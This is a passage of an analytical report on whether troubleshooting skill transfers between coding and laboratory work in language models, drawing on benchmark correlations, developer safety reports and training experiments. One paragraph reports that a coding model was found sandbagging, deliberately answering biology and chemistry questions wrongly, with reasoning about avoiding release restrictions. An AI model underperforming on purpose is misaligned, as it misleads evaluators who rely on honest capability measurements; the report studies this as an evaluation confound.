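Published data suggest that the trend towards higher scores in newer models is important but doesn't fully explain why scores in different fields go together. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks: general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition maths, short programming problems and GPQA Diamond. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in each score (correlations of 0.69 to 0.85). Removing the linear trend reduced the first component's share of the variance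 across benchmarks from 90% to 77%.

The adjusted scores still had an average correlation of 0.71. The lowest correlation, between school arithmetic and the science exam GPQA Diamond, was 0.47, so the programming test must have correlated with the science exam at 0.47 or more. This is some evidence that coding and science scores are correlated among models of the same age. But the science exam involves answering set questions, and the programming test involves writing short new functions, so neither requires much troubleshooting.

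Krakauer also compared models released within a few months of each other, where the trend hardly matters. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes the drop to developers specialising, for example by training some models more heavily on code. With only seven models in each group, the drop could easily be due to chance. If the drop is real, correlations from older models overstate how closely coding and science scores go together now.

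Adjusting for date can remove too much or too little. Suppose developers give each new generation of models more debugging practice, and this practice also improves laboratory troubleshooting. Both scores then rise together over time because of transfer, and a researcher who subtracts the trend also subtracts the evidence of transfer. A partial correlation near zero therefore doesn't prove that troubleshooting skill doesn't transfer.

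### Size as another common cause

Even models released on the same day can differ greatly in size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that the dominant factor in results from a public leaderboard of open models appeared to be a stand-in for size. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a leaderboard of this kind and linked about 40% of the variance in scores to size.

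A researcher testing whether troubleshooting is a separate skill should also control for model size, since size raises general capability. This is possible for open models but difficult for the leading commercial ones, whose developers seldom publish parameter counts.

Hardy and colleagues also warn that 4,000 leaderboard entries amount to fewer than 4,000 independent observations, because many are modified, merged or compressed versions of a few original models. If a hundred entries descend from one model that happens to be good at both code and biology, they can produce a convincing correlation from a single case.

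### How many abilities are there?

Principal components mix variation that benchmarks share with variation specific to each one. Factor analysis separates the two by treating every score as a sum of shared factors and a remainder specific to that benchmark. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applied factor analysis to the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, including long-document comprehension, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning.

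The tasks didn't group simply by subject. Medical and legal questions both belonged to the specialist knowledge factor, and a summarisation task shared a factor with maths, perhaps because both require exactness. Similarly, if there were a troubleshooting skill, tests of debugging, failed PCRs and failed reactions would share a factor on which ordinary questions about code, biology and chemistry had little weight. The tasks most closely tied to the eight factors include neither debugging nor laboratory troubleshooting, so Maimon and colleagues' results aren't direct evidence for or against such a skill.

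The eight factors found by Maimon and colleagues are also compatible with Epoch's single large component. Their analysis assumes that the factors are uncorrelated, which tends to divide any general ability among several of them. They chose the number of factors with conventional cut-offs and don't regard eight as uniquely correct. The factors were stable, however, and all eight reappeared with little change when the researchers removed 30% of the models at random.

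Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures and chose one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. This structure is close to the earlier equation for scores without the troubleshooting term. The choice wasn't clear-cut, since a version without any general factor predicted unseen answers almost as well.

A skill shared by only some of the tests would appear as a correlation between their benchmark-specific factors. Allowing these correlations in the model slightly improved the fit to the original data, but the accuracy of predictions for unseen answers fell from 0.95 to 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most of the added correlations were probably noise, so a link between debugging and laboratory scores found this way should be tested on data that wasn't used to find it.

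After subtracting the first component from the scores, Krakauer found a correlation of −0.68 between the programming test and the science exam, and negative correlations in seven of the ten pairs. Krakauer interprets this as a trade-off in which models gain one ability at the expense of another.

Much of this is arithmetic, though. When five benchmarks have equal weights, subtracting the first component amounts to subtracting each model's average score. Each model's remainders then have to add up to zero, so the remainders for different benchmarks correlate at about −0.25 on average, whatever the models are like. Krakauer's average was −0.24. Which pairs are positive may still mean something, but the overall negative tendency doesn't. The same problem would affect a search for a troubleshooting skill. A researcher who controls for an average that includes the troubleshooting tests will underestimate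 the skill, so the average has to exclude them.

### Few models, close scores and worn-out tests

Epoch AI accepted pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common. With five models, only perfect agreement or a perfect reversal would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A median over many pairs is much more reliable than any single pair, but the laboratory troubleshooting question concerns only one pair or a few.

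Correlations are also less reliable when the models are close in ability, because small differences in testing can change their order. Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, tested GPT-5.5 with two programs for running coding agents, and the model scored 51.6 with one and 45.1 with the other. The three leading models were within 4.4 points of one another, so switching programs moves GPT-5.5 from first place to third.

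Refusals can also change biology rankings. On a test of rare expert knowledge, SecureBio gives GPT-5.4 a score of 57.2% on the questions it answered, ahead of the newer GPT-5.5 at 53.2%. But GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions. Counting those as wrong lowers its score to about 48% and puts it behind GPT-5.5.

Tests that have become too easy cause a different problem. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, combined around 40 benchmarks to place about 200 models on one scale, and they concede that a single number per model is a simplification. Each benchmark has a difficulty $D$ and a slope $\alpha$, and the score follows an S-shaped curve as a model's capability $C$ rises. A simple curve of this kind is

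$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

On a benchmark with a slope of 1, two models whose capabilities differ by one unit score 50% and 73% if the weaker model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. If the weaker model's capability is four units above the difficulty, they score 98.2% and 99.3%. The capability gap is the same, but a few faulty questions could now hide it.

An old coding test can therefore make coding seem unrelated to other skills. In Krakauer's data, the programming test correlated at only 0.04 with MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge. This is probably because mostly newer models have taken MMLU-Pro, and nearly all of them do well on short programming problems. Time trends inflate correlations, while narrow ranges and easy tests lower them, so a raw figure could be wrong in either direction.

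### Coding scores against laboratory scores

Nobody appears to have published a correlation between coding scores and scores for laboratory or chemical troubleshooting. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* comes closest, comparing a coding specialist with a few similar models. SecureBio's public dashboard has much of the necessary data, covering more than three years and models from nine companies, all tested in the same way. It also includes a "Bio Capabilities Index" calculated by Epoch's method. This index would probably correlate highly with a coding index, but much of the correlation would come from three years of general progress.

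Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) allows a small comparison of recent models. It compares the company's own model, Beam, with other models whose parameters anyone can download. Reflection AI ran the biology tests itself under nearly uniform conditions. Combining figures from different developers would be riskier, because *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that the reported results for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came from an early version of the virology test with slightly different questions.

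Terminal-Bench 2.1 measures how well an agent completes command-line tasks. The virology test used here is the 107-question, text-only part of a newer version. The molecular biology test has 200 questions on routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, and uses the same all-or-nothing scoring.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Virology | Molecular biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 50.5% | 59.3% |
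| Qwen 3.8 Max | 86.6% | – | 59.0% |
| GLM 5.2 | 81.0% | 56.4% | – |
| Beam | 80.1% | 52.0% | 48.5% |
| Inkling | 63.8% | 55.5% | 51.8% |

(A dash means that Reflection AI doesn't state an exact score in its text.)

When there are no ties, the rank correlation for $n$ models is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a model's places on the two tests. For virology, the squared differences add up to 14, so the rank correlation with Terminal-Bench is −0.4. For molecular biology they add up to 2, and the correlation is +0.8.

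The two biology tests come from the same organisation and have the same format, but one gives a positive correlation and the other a negative one. This isn't surprising with only four models in each calculation. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, and four of these give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so two unrelated tests would agree this well one time in six. They would give a correlation of −0.4 or lower more than a third of the time. The best and worst virology scores are also only six points apart, and each score has a standard error of almost five points.

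Choosing models that are even closer together gives an implausible result. On SecureBio's test about human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, GLM 5.2 scored 60.7%, and Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each scored 60%. The rank correlation with Terminal-Bench is −0.9, meaning that among these five models, those better at command-line work tended to rank lower in biology. But the test has 100 questions, so the whole ranking depends on a difference of about one question.

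Three of the models in the table were also tested on *BenchBench-Protocol*, which is based on changes that scientists had made to their protocols. The correlation between their scores on it and on Terminal-Bench is 0.5 if answers made unreadable by their formatting count as wrong, and 1 if those answers are left out. Three models are too few to draw a conclusion from either figure.

Even this limited comparison isn't possible for chemistry, because AISI doesn't name the models it tested and the top two models on LabOPBench were only 0.2 points apart.

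These figures are compatible with almost anything from no link to a strong link between coding and laboratory troubleshooting. The models also aren't a random selection, because Reflection AI's text mostly gives exact scores for the leading models and those closest to Beam. Some of the coding scores seem to come from other developers, who may have used different agent software.

A larger study could do better, but it would need many models. In the earlier numerical example, the correlation left after controlling for an imperfect measure of general capability was about 0.25 without any troubleshooting skill and about 0.49 with it. A researcher would need roughly 100 independent models, preferably released close together, to have an 80% chance of telling these apart. Krakauer's whole collection of major releases from 2019 to 2025 contains 39.

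## Coding models given laboratory troubleshooting tests

Comparing coding models with general models tests for transfer more directly than correlations do. If there is a single troubleshooting skill, coding models should explain failed experiments better than equally capable general models. Meta and OpenAI have both published comparisons of this kind as part of their safety checks. Before releasing a coding model, they check whether it could help someone with dangerous biology, and several of their tests are about laboratory troubleshooting.

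### Meta's Code World Model

Code World Model (CWM) is a 32-billion-parameter model that Meta designed to write code and reason about what code does. Meta tested it for the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* alongside another coding model, Qwen3-Coder, and two general models, Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b. Anyone can download all four models.

| Model | Type | Size (billion parameters) | Virology | Molecular biology | BioLP-bench |
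|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | General | about 120 | 40.7% ± 8.3 | 47.4% ± 6.2 | 25.0% ± 3.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | General | 400 | 27.3% ± 7.4 | 41.8% ± 6.7 | 15.9% ± 2.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Coding | 480 | 25.7% ± 8.0 | 38.5% ± 6.8 | 12.5% ± 2.3 |
| CWM | Coding | 32 | 23.8% ± 6.2 | 32.7% ± 5.8 | 17.7% ± 2.7 |
| Human experts | – | – | 22.0% | 33.0% | – |

(The margins are 95% confidence intervals. The virology test is the text-only part of VCT, with 101 questions, and the molecular biology test is SecureBio's set of 200. In BioLP-bench, a model has to find the mistake that would ruin an experiment and ignore harmless changes.)

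If two models have margins $h_1$ and $h_2$, the margin for the gap between them is roughly

$$h_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{h_1^2 + h_2^2}$$

On the virology test, gpt-oss-120b leads CWM by 16.9 points, with a margin of error of 10.4 points, so the lead is probably real. Its leads over Qwen3-Coder and Llama 4 Maverick also exceed their margins of error. CWM and those two models are within four points of one another, which is far too close to rank them.

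On BioLP-bench, gpt-oss-120b is again clearly ahead of the other three models, and CWM beats Qwen3-Coder by 5.2 points, with a margin of error of 3.5. In molecular biology, the only clear result is that CWM trails the two general models. It trails Llama 4 Maverick by 9.1 points, with a margin of error of 8.9. A result that close deserves little weight, because the three tests allow 18 comparisons between pairs of models, and about one of those would exceed its margin of error by luck.

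The BioLP-bench margins of error may also be too narrow. Meta calculated them by repeatedly drawing questions at random and measuring how much the average score changed, which treats the questions as unrelated. But the questions cover only 11 laboratory techniques, so a model that knows one technique well could gain on many questions at once.

Neither coding specialist shows an advantage over the general models as a group. CWM matched the human experts in virology and molecular biology, so it evidently learned a lot of biology as well as code, which makes it a poor example of a model that knows little besides software.

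### No clear order in coding

To judge whether coding skill and laboratory skill are correlated, we also need to know which of the four models codes best. Meta's report describes CWM as competitive with larger models on software engineering benchmarks, but doesn't give bug-fixing scores for the four models. The closest tests that all four took are about computer security. In Cybench, an agent with a command line has to find a weakness in a program or system and use it to retrieve a hidden text. Like bug-fixing, this requires finding a fault, but the agent exploits the fault instead of repairing it.

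With ten attempts at each of the 40 Cybench puzzles, gpt-oss-120b solved 11, CWM and Qwen3-Coder solved 10 each, and Llama 4 Maverick solved 7. The gap between the best and worst models is about one standard error. gpt-oss-120b sometimes described how to solve a puzzle without solving it, which Meta considers a possible mild form of refusal. A second test used ten practice machines and gave the models a list of intermediate steps. None of the models broke into a machine, but Llama 4 Maverick completed 54% of the steps on average and CWM completed 41%, so the models' ranking depends on the test.

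The models failed in similar ways at a third task, finding and exploiting faults in compiled programs. None solved more than two of the 12 challenges. Meta attributes this partly to the models not using debugging tools enough and so guessing too much. The two coding specialists also had this problem, so training aimed at software doesn't guarantee good investigative habits even in software work.

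If we leave out gpt-oss-120b, the model with the lowest Cybench score has the highest scores in virology and molecular biology. This is consistent with laboratory scores depending on something other than coding, but three models with such similar scores are not enough to show it.

### Knowledge, reasoning and size

The four models finished in the same order on three SecureBio laboratory tests, which cover virology, molecular biology and human pathogens. From best to worst, they were gpt-oss-120b, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and CWM. If the three orders were unrelated, they would match once in 576 times. The order is nearly the same on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge, where Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b are practically tied at 86%, Qwen3-Coder scores 83% and CWM 78%. The SecureBio scores therefore probably reflect, at least in part, how much biology each model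 knows.

The order changes on BioLP-bench because CWM moves from last place to second. CWM scores 8 points below Llama 4 Maverick on WMDP-Bio but 2 points above it on BioLP-bench. A troubleshooting skill learned from code could explain this, since it would help a model find faults without adding to its knowledge of biology. But Qwen3-Coder should then show the same pattern, and it trails Llama 4 Maverick by about 3 points on both tests.

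Reasoning training is another possible explanation. Meta ran gpt-oss-120b at its "high" reasoning setting, and CWM's standard instructions tell it to reason before it answers. Meta lists no comparable setting for the other two models. The top two models on BioLP-bench are therefore the ones with an explicit reasoning mode. Reasoning may help more with finding the one change that matters in a long protocol than with recalling how a virus behaves.

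Meta's experiments make this explanation less certain. Meta ran CWM with six sets of instructions on four multiple-choice laboratory tests, and the model did worse with the standard instructions to reason than with no instructions.

| Test | Told to reason | No instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 28.9% | 32.3% |
| Virology | 21.8% | 24.0% |
| Human pathogens | 29.4% | 31.4% |
| ProtocolQA, multiple choice | 49.5% | 53.1% |

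The differences are small, and CWM may reason without being told to. The experiment also didn't include BioLP-bench, the test on which CWM did comparatively well. Still, the virology score varied by almost four points across the six sets of instructions, twice the gap between CWM and Qwen3-Coder. Rewording the prompt could therefore change which of the two coding specialists ranks higher.

Size could explain why CWM scores poorly on tests of knowledge, because models with fewer parameters can usually store fewer facts. But size can't explain everything, since gpt-oss-120b, the second smallest model, did best on all three laboratory tests in the first table, and Qwen3-Coder, the largest, came last on BioLP-bench. Total size also exaggerates some of the differences, because Qwen3-Coder uses only 35 billion of its 480 billion parameters for each token it produces, so the amount of computation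 is similar to CWM's.

The answer format can make gaps between models look larger. In one of Meta's tests of practical laboratory knowledge, 200 questions have a single right answer and 100 have several. gpt-oss-120b leads CWM by 7 points on the single-answer questions and by almost 14 on those with several answers. The virology test's all-or-nothing scoring has the same effect. On a question with six statements, the scores of 40.7% and 23.8% correspond to judging about 86% and 79% of the statements correctly. So a 17-point lead may come from a 7-point difference in accuracy on individual statements.

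Badly formatted answers and refusals matter less here. CWM and Llama 4 Maverick occasionally broke the multiple-choice format, but Meta used another model to extract their answers before scoring. None of the four models refused any questions on the three tests in the first table.

The comparison is too imprecise to rule out some transfer. A five-point gain in CWM's virology score from debugging practice would be only about half the margin of error for a comparison with another model. Because the models have different developers, we also don't know what CWM would have scored without its extra training on code. It would help to give all four models the same searchable library of protocols, as Meta did with scientific papers for a test of literature questions. The models would then differ less in what they could look up, so any remaining gap in scores would better reflect how they use the facts.

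### OpenAI's coding models and their siblings

OpenAI's coding models allow a better comparison because each has a general sibling that is close to it in age and design. They are named after Codex, the agent program for which OpenAI designed them. In the notation of the earlier equation for scores, the gap between a coding model and its sibling on a laboratory test is

$$S_{\text{coding}} - S_{\text{general}} = a\,\Delta G + b\,\Delta T + c\,\Delta K + \text{noise}$$

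where $\Delta$ means the difference between the two models in general capability, troubleshooting skill or knowledge of biology. Among Meta's four models, all three differences could be large. Siblings probably have much the same general capability and knowledge, so if extra coding practice improves a troubleshooting skill that also works in the laboratory, the coding model should score higher.

Two of the software tests in OpenAI's reports on these models are especially useful. In Monorepo-Bench, a model has to reproduce changes that employees made to a large internal codebase, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI-Proof Q&A contains 20 real problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day, such as an unexplained drop in performance. The model has to explain the cause using the code, logs and experimental data. This very hard test covers diagnosis alone, which makes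 it the closest software equivalent of a written laboratory question.

The comparisons below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). OpenAI describes most of the results in words, so the table has few exact scores.

| Coding model | General model | Software | Laboratory |
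|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.1 | Coding model better on all five tests | Coding model lower on TroubleshootingBench, but highest, at 40%, if refusals count as correct |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Both close to GPT-5.3-Codex on Monorepo-Bench; coding model has the best score on OpenAI-Proof Q&A, 8.33% | Similar on TroubleshootingBench; coding model best in virology |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Close on Monorepo-Bench | Similar on TroubleshootingBench |
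| GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 Thinking | General model slightly better on Monorepo-Bench | General model slightly better on TroubleshootingBench |

None of the coding models clearly outperforms its counterpart in laboratory troubleshooting. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did better than GPT-5.1 on every software test, including the diagnosis test, but their order on TroubleshootingBench depends on how one counts refusals. An older coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex, scored three percentage points below GPT-5.1 on the same test, a difference of about five answers out of 156 and less than one standard error.

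GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had the highest score on the multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, at 77%. GPT-5.2-Codex scored four points lower, a difference of only two or three of the 60 questions. It also isn't clear that the 77% resulted from coding practice, because OpenAI built GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on an updated version of its reasoning model and had trained that version on research and medical tasks as well as software.

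GPT-5.2-Codex gives the cleanest comparison, since OpenAI describes it as a version of GPT-5.2 optimized for coding. Its results are only weak evidence of a shared skill. It had the highest score on both the software diagnosis test and virology troubleshooting, but its software score was 8.33% of 20 problems, or fewer than two, so its lead on that test could easily be chance. On TroubleshootingBench, it scored about the same as GPT-5.2.

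### A coding gain without a laboratory gain

OpenAI designed GPT-5.3-Codex to combine the coding performance of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning and professional knowledge of GPT-5.2, so a large gain in the laboratory tests could have come from either the coding or the knowledge. OpenAI found that GPT-5.3-Codex scored about the same as both earlier models on TroubleshootingBench, and about the same as GPT-5.2-Codex on tacit knowledge. GPT-5.2-Codex still scored higher in virology.

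At the same time, some software scores rose sharply. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, by the blogger thezvi, gives Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores of 64% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 77.3% for GPT-5.3-Codex. In OpenAI's own security tests, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. But OpenAI reports that GPT-5.3-Codex only matched GPT-5.2 on GDPval, a test of office work in 44 occupations. The improvement therefore seems concentrated in work with computers.

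The laboratory results may be weaker evidence against transfer than they appear, because GPT-5.3-Codex may have become better at command-line work without becoming better at working out why something fails. It scored slightly lower than GPT-5.2-Codex on OpenAI-Proof Q&A, the diagnosis test, and about the same on Monorepo-Bench. If its diagnosis didn't improve, even people who believe in a single troubleshooting skill wouldn't expect its laboratory scores to rise.

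The new model may also have improved at trial and error, a part of troubleshooting that the laboratory tests leave out. In one simulated attack, the agent had to work over an unreliable connection, which OpenAI says took a lot of guessing and checking. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to do this reliably. TroubleshootingBench allows only one written answer, so this kind of persistence can't improve a model's score.

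The Codex results could hide a modest transfer effect. If a third of the 13-point gain on Terminal-Bench had carried over to TroubleshootingBench, the score would have risen by about four points, or seven questions. OpenAI might well call two scores that close similar. The results make it unlikely that coding gains carry over in full, but they don't show whether there is a small effect or none.

GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general model released a month after GPT-5.3-Codex, did slightly better than it on both TroubleshootingBench and Monorepo-Bench. It did slightly worse on the simulated attacks, where OpenAI reports 11 successes out of 15. A general model can evidently catch up with a specialist on ordinary code changes within weeks, so the two types may differ too little in coding practice for a comparison between them to be a good experiment.

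### Other differences between the siblings

Differences in refusal rates can make coding practice appear to have improved a model's laboratory knowledge when it has not. On the tacit knowledge test, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 Thinking refused, or answered only in part for safety reasons, 30% of the time, compared with 0.1% for GPT-5.2-Codex. If those answers are counted as wrong, GPT-5.2 Thinking could have scored at most 70%, while GPT-5.2-Codex scored about 73%.

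We can estimate how well GPT-5.2 Thinking did on the questions it answered. If it refused a share $r$ of the questions and its score would be $s$ with all refusals counted as correct, the share of answered questions that it got right is

$$\frac{s - r}{1 - r}$$

According to OpenAI, the model scored above 80% when refusals were counted as correct. It refused 30% of the questions, so it must have been right on more than 71% of those it answered. That is close to GPT-5.2-Codex's score, so most of the coding model's apparent lead may come from its greater willingness to answer, though this is only a rough correction. On the other laboratory tests, OpenAI found refusal rates below 4% for all the models it compared with GPT-5.3-Codex.

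A model may also give wrong answers on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned avoiding restrictions on its release. GPT-5.4 Thinking sandbagged only when the test included an explicit reason to, and its accuracy then fell by six percentage points. If GPT-5.3-Codex sandbagged on OpenAI's laboratory tests, its scores would understate its ability and could hide a transfer effect. Apollo doesn't report how often this happened on those tests.

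OpenAI also changed whether models had web access during ProtocolQA. It allowed access, with certain sites blocked, for the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex cards, then removed it for the GPT-5.3-Codex card to prevent the model from finding the original protocols. All the models in these three cards scored below the experts' median of 42%, but small differences between their scores could come from the change in web access.

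The amount of computation a model uses per answer also affects its score. On a test of basic biochemistry, such as predicting the product of a reaction, OpenAI reports scores of 31.0% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, 32.3% for GPT-5.5 and 39.3% for GPT-5.5 Pro. Moving to the newer generation added about one point, while giving the newer model much more computation added seven. A coding model that can work for longer could therefore score higher than a related model without any new skill.

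### Life-science models at code

Transfer could also run from laboratory work to software. If laboratory troubleshooting relies on a general skill, a model with extra training on laboratory problems should get better at debugging. GPT-Rosalind-5.5, the version of GPT-5.5 with extra biology training, allows a rough check.

OpenAI says that GPT-Rosalind-5.5's capabilities outside biology are comparable to those of GPT-5.5, so it doesn't publish coding scores for the model. The only software result it describes is in cybersecurity, where GPT-Rosalind-5.5 performed at or below the level of GPT-5.5. So there is no sign that the biology training improved the model's software skills, and it may have weakened them slightly. But "comparable" could cover a change of several points in either direction, and security tests measure debugging only indirectly.

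One of the biology tests requires a good deal of computing: the model must plan an analysis of realistic genetic data, check the data for problems and correct them. Finding out why a data set gives a strange result is similar to debugging. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 gained much less on this test than on TroubleshootingBench or Labwork Bench.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
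| TroubleshootingBench | 44.1% | 53.3% | 9.2 |
| Labwork Bench | 55.8% | 63.2% | 7.4 |
| Life-science research tasks | 58.8% | 63.4% | 4.6 |
| Medicinal chemistry | 25.1% | 27.5% | 2.4 |
| Genetic data analysis | 20.4% | 21.6% | 1.2 |

If the training had mainly improved a general ability to find faults, we might expect a larger gain in data analysis. The training did make the model more efficient at data analysis, with GPT-Rosalind-5.5 writing about 31% less text per task. The percentages aren't strictly comparable across tests, because a point may be harder to gain when most answers are wrong.

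The biology training didn't help with virology, which is far closer to the rest of biology than software is, so a benefit in debugging would be surprising.

The first GPT-Rosalind also had a fairly narrow advantage over GPT-5.4. OpenAI reports that it won on 6 of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, most clearly at designing the DNA and enzymes needed for cloning. If each task were a coin toss, GPT-Rosalind would win at least 6 half the time.

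OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026) describes the updated model as combining GPT-5.5's coding and tool-use skills with stronger life-science abilities. This suggests that a developer can add knowledge of biology without giving up much coding ability. However, the model isn't a fair test of whether laboratory practice can teach debugging, because GPT-5.5 was already strong at coding and a small gain from biology training would be hard to detect. A better test would use a model that is still weak at debugging and compare training on failed experiments with an equal amount of training on ordinary biology.

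## Whether training on one kind of troubleshooting improves another

In an experiment reported in 1988, the psychologists David Klahr and Sharon Carver taught debugging steps to primary-school children who were learning Logo, a language for drawing pictures with short programs. The steps were to compare what the program did with what it should have done, decide what kind of mistake could cause the difference, work out which part of the program to search, correct the mistake and run the program again. Before and after the lessons, the children also read written directions that contained a mistake, along with the intended and actual results, and had to correct the directions. After the lessons, they searched the directions more selectively and corrected them more often. Students in two earlier Logo courses without explicit debugging lessons hadn't picked up effective debugging skills.

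The directions required no specialist knowledge, so a better way of searching was enough to help. The result is good evidence that people can carry a search strategy from programs to other instructions, but someone who has never heard of PCR inhibitors would gain much less from the strategy when a PCR fails. Learning the strategy also seems to take practice. In a small comparison, novice programmers who read a tutorial on general debugging strategies used some of them slightly more often, but did no better on debugging problems.

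### Practice at fixing code

Most experiments of this kind on language models use reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the high-scoring ones.

In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) used this method to train Llama 3.3, a general model with 70 billion parameters, to fix bugs. They took their tasks from about 11 million code changes in public projects, selecting changes that answered a bug report. The model received the report and the full text of several files, including related ones that didn't need changing, so it had to locate the fault before fixing it. It earned between 0 and 1 point depending on how closely its fix resembled the developer's, and lost a point if the answer was in the wrong format.

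For comparison, they trained another copy of Llama by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. The examples came from the same code changes, mixed with general coding and conversation data.

| Test | Original Llama | Worked examples | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs, given the right files | 5.4% | 29.6% | 34.8% |
| Writing short functions | 76.2% | 73.2% | 79.9% |
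| Using software libraries (two versions) | 28.4%, 29.1% | 25.7%, 24.3% | 28.4%, 29.1% |
| Working out a function's input from its output | 60.5% | 68.4% | 71.6% |
| Working out a function's output from its input | 61.9% | 75.1% | 75.5% |
| Maths, strict answer format | 63.2% | 54.0% | 73.7% |
| Maths, lenient answer format | 70.9% | 71.7% | 73.7% |
| General knowledge | 86.5% | 85.3% | 86.8% |

The maths score rose by 10.5 points under the strict format but by only 2.8 under the lenient one, so most of the apparent gain came from following the format. The same problem exaggerates the gain in bug fixing, because the original Llama wrote a correctly formatted fix only 12% of the time. When Wei and colleagues chose its answer by a vote over 20 attempts, which removed many of the badly formatted answers, it fixed 16.6% of the bugs.

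The other gains outside bug fixing are uneven. The 3.7-point gain on short functions amounts to six more problems solved out of 164. Scores for using libraries didn't change, although Wei and colleagues list this among the skills that improved. The gain of a third of a point in general knowledge could easily be chance. The largest gains were in reasoning about what code does, which is still a software skill, and the copy trained on worked examples did nearly as well at predicting a function's output.

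The best remaining evidence of transfer beyond software is a gain of about three points in maths. That gain may not come from debugging, because the training also taught the model to reason longer before answering. Wei and colleagues didn't use reinforcement learning to train a copy of the model on writing code without debugging, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. They also didn't test laboratory or chemical troubleshooting.

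In a more recent experiment with a much stronger model, *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks written by experts. In 1,000 of them, the model changes an existing code project, and in the other 700 it uses a command line to produce a specific output. The score is the share of hidden checks that the result passes, but in the code projects it falls to zero if the model breaks anything that used to work.

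After one pass through the tasks, the model did better on all six coding benchmarks that Mehta and colleagues tried. Its score rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro and from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, which involves adding new features. On SWE-Marathon, where tasks can take hours, it completed five of 20 instead of one.

The researchers also compared the model's work before and after training on tasks it could solve only after training. One task was to write a program that solves a two-dimensional equation, without any reference answers. Before training, the model treated the problem as effectively one-dimensional and checked its program against data based on the same assumption, so the check couldn't reveal the mistake. After training, it chose a two-dimensional solution, calculated the input that should produce it, and used the pair as an independent test.

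Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model transferred a way of finishing work and already had most of the knowledge it needed. This habit could plausibly help in a laboratory, where a control is useful only if it doesn't share the suspected fault. But all six benchmarks involve work on a computer, and examples taken from newly solved tasks will tend to show good habits. The experiment also included only one training run and no comparison with a copy of the model trained on something else.

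Research on other kinds of training makes partial transfer plausible. Mehta and colleagues report that Huan and colleagues found reinforcement learning on maths carried over to other fields better than supervised fine-tuning on the same problems. They also report Yue and colleagues' argument that much of the gain from reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks comes from making the model more likely to give solutions it could already find. If Yue and colleagues are right, debugging practice might help a model use the laboratory knowledge it has without adding to it.

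### From office work to software

Working habits learned in training can improve a model's performance in a field that the training didn't cover. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B on 363 office tasks, such as combining information from several spreadsheets. None of the tasks involved software engineering, yet the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

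The model solved 77 tasks that it had failed before. The overall gain was about 42 tasks, so it must also have failed about 35 that it had previously solved. If each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split this uneven would happen about once in 10,000 times, so the overall gain is probably not due to chance. On 40 office tasks kept out of the training, the model gained 17.5 points, about three times its overall gain.

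After training, the model's behaviour changed in ways that matter for troubleshooting. In the software tasks, it ran a standard test program in 73% of its attempts, up from 38%. Troubleshooting in an office or a laboratory starts with noticing that a result can't be right. In a separate test of office tools, the original model had to calculate how often clicks on a website led to views of a store. It divided the two numbers the wrong way round and got rates above 100%, which it called strange before carrying on. The trained model divided them correctly.

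Before the reinforcement learning, the model imitated 3,000 successful runs by a different model, Kimi K2.6, so some of the gain may come from copying that model's working habits. Ritchie and colleagues also didn't compare office training with an equal amount of software training, and they note that greater persistence or better tool use could explain part of the improvement. The experiment shows that training in one field can help in another, but it didn't isolate troubleshooting or include a laboratory test.

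### Chemistry and its own training

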